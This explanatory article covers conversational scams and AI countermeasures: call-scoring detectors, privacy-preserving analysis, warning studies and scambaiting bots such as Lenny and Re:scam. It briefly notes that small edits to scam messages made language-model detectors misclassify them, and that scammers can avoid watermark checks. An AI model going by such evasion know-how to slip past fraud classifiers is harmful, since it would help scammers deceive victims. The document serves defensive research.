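# Conversational AI as a defence against scammers

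## How scams by conversation work and where AI can intervene

In a scam by conversation, a scammer, who may be a person or a program, talks someone into handing over money, passwords or access to a computer. The conversation can happen by phone, text message, email or social media. Security specialists call this method social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring a person into doing something harmful, without attacking the computer itself.

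Phone companies, banks and researchers now use conversational AI against this kind of fraud. Some of their software monitors a conversation between a scammer and a real customer and warns the customer. Other software poses as a victim. People did this themselves long before AI could, either to waste a scammer's time or to gather information, and called it scambaiting. A baiting bot is an AI system that scambaits by voice or text. It uses a language model, which is an AI system trained on text, to produce its replies, and it keeps up a victim persona with an invented identity, history and manner.

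### One call, from first contact to cash-out

In a fake technical-support call, a scammer phones a customer and claims to work for the customer's internet provider. The scammer says that hackers have got into the customer's computer and that the customer must stay on the line while they fix it together. The scammer sounds patient and knows some jargon, so the customer begins to trust the scammer as well as fear the hackers. The customer then follows the scammer's instructions to install a program that lets someone else see and control the screen.

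The scammer then says that the hackers can now reach the customer's savings and that the money has to move to a "safe" account today. Once the customer agrees, the scammer reads out the payment details, which are the name and number of the receiving account, and the customer makes the transfer. Soon afterwards the money is laundered, which means it is moved through other accounts, often abroad or into cryptocurrency, until its origin is hard to trace.

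Scammers commonly tell people that their savings need protecting. According to Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*, some of the costliest scams of that year began with fake security alerts and persuaded people to move money to "protect" it. Other technical-support scams sell a useless service. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, described one such case in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to Congress. The agency alleged that two operations in Cyprus, Restoro and Reimage, used telemarketing and pop-up messages to sell computer repairs that people did not need, and that the payment processor Paddle gave them access to American debit and credit cards.

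*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) divides a scam conversation into four stages: building trust, establishing the false story, requesting payment or credentials, and disclosure, when the scammer reveals where the money should go. The scammer moves to the next stage when confident enough that the other party is a real victim worth more effort, not according to a fixed script or timetable. Until then the scammer probes, stalls or hangs up, so the information most useful to an investigator tends to come out last.

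### How long a scam takes, and who does the work

The technical-support call needs a scammer on the line for an hour or an afternoon. Many scams need almost no human work, and some need weeks of daily attention. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) sorts scams into three classes by how much human work they need.

Quick scams use one or a few urgent messages about something like a lottery prize or an unpaid parcel fee. Fake texts about overdue road tolls work this way, and the FTC partly blames them for a 40% rise in reports of government impostors in 2025. A program sends the messages in bulk and the victim can often pay online, so the scammer spends very little time on each target.

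Technical-support and account-recovery scams last hours, occasionally days. The lure is often still automated, but whoever responds reaches an on-call scammer, who has to keep a live conversation going until the victim gives up remote access, a password or a first payment. In some operations, one tier of workers obtains access and another handles the payout.

A romance-baiting scam, also called pig butchering, builds affection or friendship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Spokoyny and colleagues recorded one that targeted their own research bot. A stranger greeted the bot's persona on the social network Truth Social and, after five days and only a dozen messages, asked to move to WhatsApp. There the scammer sent daily morning greetings, photographs, and messages about meals and exercise. Bitcoin came up through a magazine article. On day 12 the scammer pressed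 the persona to install a trading app from outside the official app store. The researchers kept the conversation going until day 28 without installing it, and the scammer's tone turned to concern ("I'm very worried about you"). Many of the people who type such messages work in scam compounds, guarded sites where criminals force large numbers of workers, often trafficked, to run scams.

Spokoyny and colleagues estimate that the quick and the hours-long scams typically return under $2,000 per victim, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for a successful romance-baiting scam. The estimate for the hours-long scams looks too low as a guide to what scammers can hope for. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 47,794 technical-support complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $2.13 billion. That is about $44,700 per complaint, slightly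 more than the average for confidence and romance fraud, though well short of the $118,500 for investment fraud. The typical victim may well lose far less, because people who lose a fortune are more likely to complain than people who lose $300, and a few huge losses raise the average. Even so, one large payment can cover the wages for many unsuccessful calls.

### Payments that the victim makes

Banks classify fraud by who makes the payment. In an unauthorised fraud, a third party moves the money without the account holder's permission. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the scammer persuades the victim to make the payment. The technical-support call is an unauthorised fraud if the scammer uses the remote-control program to make the transfer unseen, and an APP scam if the customer makes it.

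Banks have become fairly good at stopping unauthorised fraud. British banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take that way in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by the trade body UK Finance, which uses its members' data. Banks have much less evidence of fraud in an authorised push payment (APP) because, as Satyam and colleagues point out, the usual indicators all look legitimate. The right customer logs in from the usual device with the correct password.

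Banks can still warn the customer and check whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account. UK Finance thinks these measures may help where a scammer diverts a payment meant for someone legitimate, for example by sending a house buyer false account details for a solicitor. They do much less against fake investments, because the victim believes the payee is genuine and is likely to pay despite warnings, and the first payments are often too small to look unusual.

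The British figures fit that explanation. Diverted payments fell from over half of APP losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025, while losses to fake sellers, investments, romances and advance fees rose by 35% in 2025 alone. Impersonation scams, which include technical-support calls, fell to their lowest level since 2020. UK Finance credits the industry's investment and customer education, though its members have some interest in that explanation. Impersonation scams are growing in the United States, where technical-support complaints to the FBI rose by about a third between 2024 and 2025.

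Who bears the loss also differs by country. Britain has required banks to reimburse APP victims since 7 October 2024, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025). The rule covers eligible victims of domestic transfers, normally up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks share the liability. An independent review found that the regulator's policies reduced losses in their first year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). However, UK Finance's count, which also includes international payments and larger companies, rose over 2025. American victims fare worse, according to a Senate investigation cited by Satyam and colleagues. It found that the three largest banks behind Zelle, a US payment network, reimbursed APP victims only 12% of the time in 2023.

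### Mule accounts

The account number that a scammer reads out usually belongs to a mule account, a bank account that scammers use to receive and move stolen money. These accounts are often in another person's name, so the number rarely leads straight to the scammer. Scammers recruit many of the account holders through fake job offers or romances, and some holders don't know they are part of a scam.

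One such account appeared twice in the FBI's files in spring 2025. In March, an elderly buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to it after receiving a fraudulent email that appeared to come from a title company. When the FBI had the account frozen, its owner turned out to be the victim of a different scam, who had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April, a city government in Oregon wired over $6 million to the same account after another fraudulent email. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried the payment with the sending bank, which recalled it. Neither theft began with a phone call, but the case shows that obtaining a single account number can stop payments from multiple unconnected victims.

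Speed matters because scammers move stolen money quickly. The FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds handled 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. That $1.16 billion was only a small part of what Americans reported losing.

### Reported losses

| Body and period | Reported losses | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2025 | $15.9 billion | 3 million consumer fraud reports, online and offline |
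| FBI, 2025, all complaints | $20.9 billion | About 1 million complaints of internet crime, including data breaches and ransomware |
| FBI, 2025, fraud only | $17.7 billion | 452,868 of those complaints |
| UK Finance, 2025 | £576.4 million | 248,070 APP cases in which a victim lost money |
| UK Finance, January to June 2026 | £316 million | 138,345 APP cases in which a victim lost money |

The two American totals overlap, so they can't be added together. The FBI's complaint centre is one of nearly 180 sources that feed the FTC's database, and AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, also notes the overlap. The $20.9 billion includes crimes in which nobody talked a victim into anything, so it is not a total for scams alone. Even the $17.7 billion includes about $3 billion of business email compromise, in which the victims are often companies.

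All these numbers leave out victims who tell no one. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The agency estimates that American consumers could have lost as much as $195.9 billion to fraud in 2024, about sixteen times the reported losses, so the real total is very uncertain.

The most useful figures for a phone company are British. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), 16% of APP cases in the first half of 2026 began on telecommunications networks, but they accounted for 33% of the money lost. That works out at an average loss of roughly £4,700 a case, compared with about £1,300 for cases that began online.

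### Where AI can act on the call

AI can first intervene before the customer picks up. In call diversion, a phone company sends a suspected scam call to a baiting bot, which answers in the customer's place. The main danger is a false positive, which is a legitimate call, message or person wrongly treated as a scam. For example, a real engineer from the internet provider would end up talking to a bot while the customer waited at home for the call. Operators can avoid most of that risk by using decoy numbers, which are phone numbers or accounts with no real user, kept so that scammers will contact them. However, a call to a decoy number has no customer on the other end to protect.

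If the call reaches the customer, software can check the conversation for signs of a scam and warn the customer before they transfer money. But the scammer is still on the line and may persuade the customer to ignore the warning. Longer scams leave more time for a warning, which many victims need. When the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% did not know they were being scammed.

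A bot that has taken the call can keep the scammer busy by asking questions, pretending to misunderstand and claiming that its computer is slow. It can also pose as a customer who is ready to pay and ask where to send the money. Whoever runs the bot can then report the account details to the bank that holds the account, which can investigate and close it. Closure depends on the bank believing the report and acting quickly.

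### Occupying time and gathering intelligence

A baiting bot can occupy the scammer's time or gather intelligence, above all the details of mule accounts. The value of occupying the scammer's time depends on the kind of scam. A bulk text about a parcel fee has no person behind it to delay, but on a technical-support line, each hour with a bot is an hour of paid labour that the scammer cannot spend on a potential victim.

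For much of a call, filling time and getting an account number require the same approach, because the bot has to keep the scammer on the line through the early stages before any account number comes up. The aims conflict near the end. A bot that only has to fill time does best by delaying the payment for as long as the scammer will tolerate, whereas a bot that needs the number has to reach the payment stage before the scammer loses patience. Once it has the number, more talk only delays the report to the bank, unless there are further accounts to learn about.

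Asking for the number is also risky. Scammers screen out baiting bots and other unprofitable contacts, and a victim who seems too curious about bank accounts may fail this screening. Satyam and colleagues describe a choice between probing aggressively and preserving cover. The scammer also faces a dilemma, because hanging up on a real victim means losing a payment, while trusting a bot can mean losing a mule account. Once scammers recognise a bot, it may need a new persona.

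The operator's aim affects how it measures success. A bot can increase average call length by stalling, but it increases the disclosure rate, the share of conversations in which the scammer reveals payment details, by steering the conversation towards those details. The disclosure rate will be lower if the operator counts calls in which the scammer hung up after ten seconds.

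## Detecting a scam while the conversation is under way

To warn a customer or divert a call, software has to recognise the scam, preferably before the scammer asks for money. A typical detector checks the phone network's data on the caller, converts the speech into a form a model can analyse, scores the conversation so far, and acts when the score passes a threshold.

### From the caller's number to an alert

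Phone companies have some evidence before anyone speaks, because their records show who called whom, when, how often and for how long. A number that makes hundreds of short calls to strangers stands out. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that maps callers as a network and identifies which calling patterns go with fraud. These checks are cheap and nobody has to listen to the call, but they work poorly when the scammer's number looks normal. *Why Can't Telco Stop '010' Voice Phishing Calls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that South Korean operators face criticism for failing to block voice phishing (phone scams) from numbers that begin with 010, the prefix of ordinary Korean mobile numbers.

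During a call, a detector can either transcribe the speech or analyse the audio directly. In *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026), transcripts of 100 Turkish calls consistently gave better results than the raw audio, even though transcription adds a step and discards the tone of voice. This was mainly because the models' content filters blocked audio containing profanity, intimidation or police impersonation, which are common in real scams. Correcting the transcripts by hand made almost no difference, so a detector can probably work with imperfect speech recognition.

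A model then scores the conversation, and updates the score as it continues. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Preserving Real-Time Scam Detection and Conversational Scambaiting*, propose two ways to do this for text chats, in a system called AI-in-the-Loop. Both start by giving each of the suspected scammer's messages its own score. The first method adds the scores up. The second keeps a moving average:

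e_t = φ · s_t + (1 − φ) · e_(t−1), with φ = 2 / (T + 1)

Here s_t is the score of message t, e_t is the moving average after that message, and T is the number of messages so far. If three messages score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, then φ is 0.5, the moving average goes from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.525, and the sum of the scores is 1.2. The moving average suits scams that turn suspicious late. The sum never falls, so a long chat with a harmless friend could eventually pass a fixed threshold. The system combines either the moving average or the sum with a separate score for the whole conversation, including the user's replies.

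The operator chooses the threshold. A lower one catches more scams, and catches them earlier, but it also produces more false positives.

### How much of the call a detector needs

Vo and colleagues built StreamFraudNet, a detector that scores raw audio during the call. It cuts the audio into two-second pieces and analyses five at a time, so the first score comes after 10 seconds and a new one every two seconds. A pretrained speech model turns each piece into numbers that describe the sound. A small network processes the pieces in order and gives the 10-second window a score between 0 and 1. The score for the call is a weighted average of all the windows so far. The weights depend on the scores, so a few suspicious moments can count for more than a minute of small talk.

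The researchers used ROC-AUC to measure how well the scores separate scam calls from legitimate ones. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen scam call scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 320 English test calls, half of them scams, StreamFraudNet reached 0.953 after 10 seconds, 0.984 after 20 and 0.996 after 60.

Those calls were easier than real ones. Synthetic voices read scripted dialogues, without interruptions or a bad line. A comparison model given only each call's length reached 0.86 with three training runs combined, which suggests that the scam and legitimate scripts differ in ways that have little to do with deception. StreamFraudNet classified only 71% of 7,021 Mandarin test calls from another dataset correctly. Labelling every call a scam would have scored 53%, and a much larger audio model that reasons before it answers scored 84%.

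StreamFraudNet's training also did not reward early decisions, because the only labels were whether each complete call was a scam. A version that analysed the call so far as a single window had higher average scores at every point. The recordings had no labels marking where the deception begins, so the researchers could not measure the delay between the first suspicious remark and an alert.

The value of an early score depends on the scam. A caller who wants a one-time password may get it within a minute. In a technical-support scam that lasts an hour, waiting 60 seconds for a more accurate score does the customer almost no harm.

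### False alarms when scams are rare

Suppose that 1 call in 1,000 is a scam, and that a detector catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate calls. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 are scams, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate calls, so only 95 of its 1,094 flags, about 9%, are correct.

Researchers often test detectors on sets in which about half the calls are scams. On such a set, 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The table shows how the results for 100,000 calls change with the share of scams and the false positive rate, assuming the detector catches 95% of scams in every case.

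| Share of calls that are scams | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 95 | 19,980 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 20 | 1% | 4,750 | 950 | 83% |

As the last row shows, if simple checks on the caller's number first remove most legitimate calls, the same model becomes far more reliable on the rest. Google's detector for Android phones, for example, ignores calls with saved contacts, according to Android Authority.

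Whether 9% is good enough depends on what the software does when it flags a call. A false warning briefly worries the customer, and people who get too many start to ignore the real ones. Wrongly diverting a call is worse, because the customer never receives it.

In the 9% example, the detector makes about 10.5 false diversions for every correct one, so stopping a scam call has to be worth at least 10.5 times the harm of losing a genuine call. Most scam calls would fail anyway, so suppose that 1 in 500 would succeed and cost the victim £4,700, roughly the British average for cases that begin on telecommunications networks. Each correct diversion then saves £9.40 on average, which is enough only if each false diversion does less than 90p of harm, and missing a call from a hospital does much more. The bot may also help by occupying the scammer or collecting account details, but automatic diversion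 still needs far more reliable detection than a warning does.

### Analysing calls without sending them away

A detector that monitors every call also processes medical news, family arguments and bank details. If the analysis happens on the phone, the company that provides the detector never receives this information, so it can't leak it or use it for something else. But a phone can only run a small model.

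*One Size Fits All?* (Wang, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts of real Chinese phone calls to compare large models running on remote servers with small models of the kind that could run on a phone. The four large models classified 96% to 98% of the calls correctly, and the two small ones 62% to 79%. The best small-model result came from Qwen3-4b when it reasoned before answering. It caught every scam but, judging by its scores, also flagged about 42% of the legitimate calls. Without the reasoning step, it flagged only about 10% of the legitimate calls but missed half the scams.

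Specialised training can close much of this gap. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 571 recorded calls in which Korean scammers posed as prosecutors. They split the calls into thousands of partial conversations and added an equal number of legitimate ones, in which a police officer summons someone to the station. The models had to decide whether each conversation was a scam, predict the caller's next sentence and explain that sentence's purpose.

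The best of these models, with 10.8 billion parameters, classified 98% of the test conversations correctly, compared with 90% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no special training. This lead of eight percentage points in detection is smaller than the 13% improvement over GPT-4o advertised in the paper. The lead was larger in predicting the scammer's next sentence.

The researchers meant the winning model to run on a secure police server. They also considered three smaller models for phones. Training raised one from 58% to 94% and another from 55% to 91%, but the third reached only 74%.

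Training mainly reduced false alarms. GPT-4o missed almost no scams but wrongly flagged about a fifth of the genuine police calls, while the trained 10.8-billion-parameter model flagged about 2% of them. Genuine police calls are hard to classify because a real summons sounds much like a fake one, so a detector might do better on everyday calls. But if the 2% rate applied to all calls and 1 in 1,000 was a scam, the model would raise about 20 false alarms for every correct one.

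The training calls also date from 2015 to 2019 and cover only one kind of scam. Scammers can change their wording. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which small, targeted edits to scam messages made language models misclassify many more of them. The paper's own detector looks up current company policies and known scams before classifying a conversation, so the operator can update that material without retraining the model.

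#### Removing personal details first

Another approach is to use a large remote model but hide the sensitive parts of the call from it. Wang and colleagues built MASK (Modular Adaptive Sanitization Kit) to do this. Software on the phone edits the transcript before sending it, and users choose how much to remove.

The mildest method replaces names, phone numbers, organisations and other identifying details with labels such as "[NAME]". A stricter one sends a short summary written by a small model running on the phone. The other two send only numbers, one reporting how often certain telltale words occur and the other how many personal details of each type appear.

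The researchers compared the methods by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most scams and most of its flags are right. The four remote models scored 0.96 to 0.98 on the full transcripts and 0.94 to 0.98 when labels replaced details. Scores fell to 0.84 to 0.88 with summaries, 0.48 to 0.82 with word counts, and 0.11 to 0.18 with counts of personal details. Detection evidently depends much more on the course of the conversation, such as a threat followed by a request for money, than on the names.

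Qwen2.5-Max raised no false alarms on the full transcripts, but its scores imply that it flagged about 12% of legitimate calls even under the mildest method, which replaced personal details with labels. The privacy result is also overstated. The researchers report that labelling removed 100% of personal details, but they checked this with the same kind of software that had found the details. If that software misses a name, the name stays in the transcript and the check doesn't count it.

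#### Learning from private conversations

Detectors need new examples as scams change, and the best examples are in people's private calls and messages. Federated learning can use these examples without collecting them. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own conversations and sends only the changes to the model's parameters to a central server. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to phones with more data, and sends out the improved model. Someone who intercepts the changes may still be able to reconstruct parts of a conversation, so the phone can add random noise to the changes before sending them.

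AI-in-the-Loop combines this kind of training with detection and baiting. When the score for a chat passes the threshold, the system alerts the user and offers to let a bot take over. The bot drafts five replies and discards any with too high a risk of revealing personal information or helping the scammer. It sends the remaining reply with the highest value of

f = α · log(1 + E) − γ · H²

where E estimates how likely the scammer is to keep talking, H is the estimated harm, and α and γ set the balance between them. Squaring H makes the penalty rise steeply as the risk grows.

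The paper's detection results should be read with caution, because its table for standard language classifiers lists very high F1 scores alongside high error rates, and the two can't both be right. DistilBERT, for example, has an F1 of 0.97 on a dataset where it reportedly missed 27% of the scams. A detector that misses 27% can't score above about 0.84, even if it never raises a false alarm. Several other rows have the same problem.

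MD-Judge, the model the researchers preferred to run the whole system, has more believable but less impressive figures. It wrongly flagged 20% to 32% of legitimate conversations in three of the four datasets, and none in the fourth. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were a scam, about 1 flag in 200 would be right at the 20% rate, so it is essential to ask the user before the bot steps in.

The federated part was a simulation with 10 clients and 30 rounds of training. It measured the quality of the bot's replies, not the accuracy of detection, so it does not support the paper's claim that local training improves detection over time. The engagement score for the replies hardly rose, from 0.797 after five rounds to 0.805 after 30. In these tests, the bot answered messages from existing conversations, many of them synthetic, and never faced a live scammer.

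### Detectors that people can use now

Google's Scam Detection runs during calls on the company's Pixel phones. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a warning if, for example, a caller asks for payment in gift cards to complete a delivery. The user can then end the call or continue. In February 2026, Droid Life's *Google Adds One of the Best Pixel Calling Features* reported that the feature was coming to Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones.

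Google's help page *Use Scam Detection* states that the feature is off until the user turns it on, and that all processing happens on the phone, which neither stores nor sends audio or transcripts. Pixel 9 and later phones use Gemini Nano, a small version of Google's language model, and older phones use other on-device models. The page warns that detection is "not 100% accurate".

Pixel owners in 12 countries can use Google's scam detection feature for calls, and the company claims in *Staying One Step Ahead* that it is "already helping millions of users". That number describes how many people the feature reaches, but not how many scams it caught or how many genuine calls it flagged.

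South Korea's three mobile operators, SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus, use detectors that analyse what the caller says and compare the voice with those of past scammers, according to *AI 보이스피싱 탐지, 대통령상 받았다* (박, 2026). This needed a special exemption from the privacy regulator, which spent 10 months reviewing the design with KT and the national forensic service. The software extracts features from criminals' recordings that nobody can turn back into speech, and compares them with the caller's voice only on the customer's phone.

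By September 2026 the operators had issued 5,782 "dangerous voice" alerts. That count doesn't show how many were correct, and 박 notes concerns about false alarms. In the year to September, the first of a government campaign against voice phishing, recorded cases fell by 40% to 12,554 and losses by 43% to 632 billion won. The detectors may have helped, but these figures cover the whole campaign and don't isolate the detectors' effect. Losses had also risen by 47% in 2025, so some of the fall may be a return to normal after an unusually bad year.

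The operators are now collecting and analysing more of the call audio. Edaily's *말투·목소리까지 분석해 보이스피싱 잡는다”…KT, AI 탐지 3.0 출시* (2026) reports that KT's latest version, launched in November 2026, analyses the caller's manner of speaking and vocal characteristics as well as the content of the call. *LG유플러스 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집 …보이스피싱 탐지 고도화* (박, 2026) reports that LG Uplus, which previously trained its AI only on transcripts, has started collecting original call recordings from users who consent. On-device analysis therefore doesn't rule out collecting calls for training.

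Korea's telecommunications standards body has also adopted a common test for software that detects watermarks, hidden signals in AI-generated speech (박, 2026, *AI 보이스피싱 탐지 기준 생긴다*). The test checks whether the software still works on noisy or low-quality audio. It will make products easier to compare, but scammers can avoid detection by using a voice generator that adds no watermark.

#### Assistants that question the caller

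A screening assistant answers a call from an unknown caller and asks what the caller wants before the customer picks up. This protects the customer from pressure at the start of the conversation, and a legitimate caller only has to explain why they are calling. Screening a legitimate caller by mistake therefore does less harm than fully diverting the call, provided that the assistant eventually puts the caller through.

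RoboHalt, a research system from 2023, talked to callers to tell humans from recordings and passed on only the humans, so a human scammer could still get through. *Robot Operator* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small humanoid robot that also tries to judge the caller's purpose. It sits in the home and answers internet calls using GPT-4o. The robot collects three minutes of speech, picks out sentences with words such as "account", "bank" or "police", and sorts them into four groups, three of which the researchers labelled as fraud. If at least half of the sentences fall into those three groups, the robot announces "Fraud warning" three times while GPT-4o keeps the caller talking. Otherwise it tells the customer that the call is safe.

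The paper gives no accuracy figures. The researchers took all the sentences from online posts about fraud, and even the supposedly safe group contains advice such as never clicking on links in emails. This is a serious weakness, because the system learned nothing from ordinary calls and there is little reason to trust it when it labels a call safe.

### Whether people heed the warning

A correct warning is useful only if it changes what the customer does. Kim and colleagues tested this with 90 adults aged 20 to 59, in three groups of 30. Everyone heard the same caller, posing as a prosecutor, follow a five-stage script while the words appeared on a screen. One group got no warnings. Another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information in stage 4. The third got repeated predictions of what the caller would say next, along with a sound, the police logo and a message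 that the call was a scam.

After each stage, participants rated the caller from 1, meaning a real investigator, to 7, meaning a scammer. The table shows the averages.

| Stage of the call | No warning | One warning, at stage 4 | Continuous prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduces a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| 2. Links the listener to the crime | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| 3. Sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
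| 4. Asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 5. Announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The researchers conclude that continuous prompts work and that a single warning does no better than none. The differences between the three groups were statistically significant only at stages 4 and 5, and the comparison between one warning and none was not significant (p = 0.339).

That second comparison dilutes any effect of the single warning, because it averages all five stages and the warning appeared only at the fourth. By stage 5, the group with one warning was 1.2 points more suspicious than the group with none. Judging by the published averages and spreads, that gap would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison (t is about 2.3). Continuous prompts added only another 0.1 points. The experiment gives some support for warning people when the caller asks about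 money, but little evidence that constant prompting works better.

The researchers could not ethically run a realistic scam, so they told everyone beforehand that the call might be one. As a result, even the group without warnings started at 5.07, already leaning towards "scammer". Real victims usually have no such preparation. They might benefit more from a warning because they start out less suspicious, or they might dismiss it because they already trust the caller.

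The prompts were also better than a real detector's would be, since the researchers selected accurate predictions. Every participant heard a scam, so the experiment can't show whether the prompts would make people distrust a genuine prosecutor. It measured suspicion, but a suspicious person may still pay.

A real scammer can also respond to the warning. Kim and colleagues describe scammers who answer a "fake prosecutor" alert with legal threats and forged court documents. In the scripts in their data, scammers also tell victims not to discuss the case with anyone and to take the call alone, claiming that another person's voice would spoil the recording. The phone's warning may then be the only contrary advice the victim gets.

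## Building a bot that passes for a victim

A baiting bot talks to the scammer in the customer's place, but it is useful only while the scammer believes it is a real victim. The earliest bots could fool a caller for minutes at a time without understanding anything the caller said.

### Lenny and Re:scam

Lenny is a set of 16 recordings of a man playing a rambling old man who is hard of hearing. *Using chatbots against voice spam* (Sahin, Relieu and Francillon, 2017) studied one installation with about 500 users. Users transferred unwanted callers to Lenny by hand, or set up automatic forwarding for numbers they already knew.

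The software plays the recordings in order, whatever the caller says. It opens with "Hello, this is Lenny" and waits for an answer. When the caller has spoken and then stayed silent for 1.55 seconds, it plays the next recording. If the caller says nothing for seven seconds, it plays a series of "Hello?" recordings. The first four recordings only make sense at the start of a call, so after the sixteenth the software goes back to the fifth and continues from there until the caller gives up.

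Lenny looks more effective in its published calls than in its logs. The 200 calls that Sahin and colleagues analysed from the installation's YouTube channel averaged 10 minutes 13 seconds, but the owner had chosen which calls to publish. The logs cover 19,402 calls over 18 months, and 78% ended within two minutes, often because the forwarding failed or an automatic dialler never connected an employee. The other 4,094 calls averaged 5.6 minutes. According to Vice's *The Story of Lenny, the Internet's Favorite Telemarketing Troll*, the person who publishes the recordings estimates that only 1 to 2% of calls last longer than 10 minutes.

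The longer calls still used up more than 385 hours of callers' time, but most of those callers were probably not scammers. Only 59 of the 200 calls in the sample were scams, and most of the rest were sales calls about things like home repairs and electricity contracts. The scam calls were also noticeably shorter.

Fixed replies work best on a caller who follows a script. Such a caller asks yes-or-no questions worded to get a yes, and Lenny's first recordings happen to suit these questions. In the second, Lenny says he is having trouble hearing, so the caller repeats the question, often more briefly. The third is a "yes" and the fourth is a more enthusiastic "yes". In one call, a saleswoman asked whether she was speaking to the person responsible for the electricity bill, repeated the question when Lenny said he couldn't hear her, got her "yes" and began her pitch.

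Later recordings digress into family stories, and the caller has to wait for a chance to return to business. The voice also stumbles and corrects itself. This makes Lenny sound old and gives the caller an explanation for any answer that doesn't fit. Seven callers thought he had dementia or tried to reach his nurse. The recordings had started to repeat in 72% of the 200 calls, but the caller said they were talking to a machine in only 11. Other callers may have noticed and hung up without saying so.

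The script fails when the caller needs a particular answer or action. One caller asked three times whether Lenny had a security system, because a cheerful "yes" didn't settle the question. Every technical-support scammer in the sample hung up without a goodbye, and a fifth of them swore, probably because Lenny never followed their instructions. A bot with a fixed script is also useless for gathering intelligence, since it can't ask for an account number at the right moment.

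Netsafe (2017), an online safety organisation in New Zealand, launched a similar bot for email, called Re:scam. People could forward suspicious emails to the bot, which then took over the exchange. Netsafe advertised it as AI, but *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) describes the original as a set of fixed templates. A later version used a language model to vary its personas and make its replies more coherent.

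Netsafe's figures for wasted time are estimates, because nobody outside the scam can see how long a scammer spends on an email or whether a person reads it. Soon after the launch, The Independent's *Email scammers targeted by new bot* reported more than 16,000 emails and 25 days of scammers' time. Netsafe's *ReScam returns* (2024) gives totals for the 2017 version of more than a million emails and five years. Both work out at between two and three minutes per email, so Netsafe probably multiplied the number of emails by an assumed time for each.

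### Holding a conversation by voice

Email gives a bot hours to reply, whereas on the phone it has a few seconds. A modern voice bot first has to detect that the caller has finished speaking. Speech recognition then turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply that fits the persona and the conversation so far, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. Unlike Lenny, such a bot can answer the question that the caller asked. But every step takes time, and the caller hears the total as silence:

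pause = wait for silence + speech recognition + language model + speech synthesis

*Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the language model alone takes 1.5 to 6 seconds per turn. The model runs three times in each turn, to choose a tactic, write the reply and check what personal information the reply contains. The paper concludes that this delay is acceptable because earlier research on human scambaiting found that callers tolerate pauses of 3 to 5 seconds, but the top of the estimated range exceeds that. Adding Lenny's 1.55-second wait would make the pause about 3 to 7.6 seconds, before any time for speech recognition or synthesis.

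A designer can shorten the pause before each reply by using a faster model, or by having the bot speak the first words while the model is still writing the rest. The bot can also fill the pause by saying "hold on, let me find my glasses". An elderly persona makes some slowness believable, but not a six-second delay before giving its own name.

Shortening the wait for silence to half a second would make the bot keep cutting the scammer off, because people pause in the middle of sentences.

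Scammers also interrupt. Several callers shouted "sir please stop" at Lenny or clapped their hands, but the recording kept playing. A better bot has to listen while it talks and stop when the caller cuts in, but not when the caller just says "uh-huh". It also has to keep track of which part of its reply it didn't say, or it may later refer to something the scammer never heard.

Background noise makes all of this harder. In a busy call centre, other people's voices can hide the end of the scammer's sentence, so the bot keeps waiting. Speech recognition can also pick up a colleague's words and pass them to the model as if the scammer had said them.

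### What human scambaiters have learned

People who bait scammers by phone have already had to solve many of these problems. In *Beyond the Prank*, Alsyefi, Edwards and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 of them, all with experience of technical-support scams.

About half described preparing a victim persona before the call. One keeps a cheat sheet for each persona, with an invented birthday, address, Social Security number and credit card numbers. Another said keeping these details consistent is a constant challenge. Software can look them up instantly, as long as someone has written them down.

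The voice also has to be convincing. Participants said that scammers grow suspicious of voice changers that sound "static-y", and one complained that too many scambaiters use the same old-lady voice. Some prefer dedicated hardware because they find that software leaves audible flaws. Reusing a voice is an even bigger problem for bots, because a company that uses even an excellent synthetic voice for thousands of calls gives scammers many chances to learn to recognise it.

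Background sounds need to match the story. Scammers sometimes send a victim out to withdraw cash or buy gift cards and stay on the line during the trip. One participant plays car horns to suggest driving. Another acts out the whole trip, with sound effects for the car, the walk and the shop, and also plays the shop assistant.

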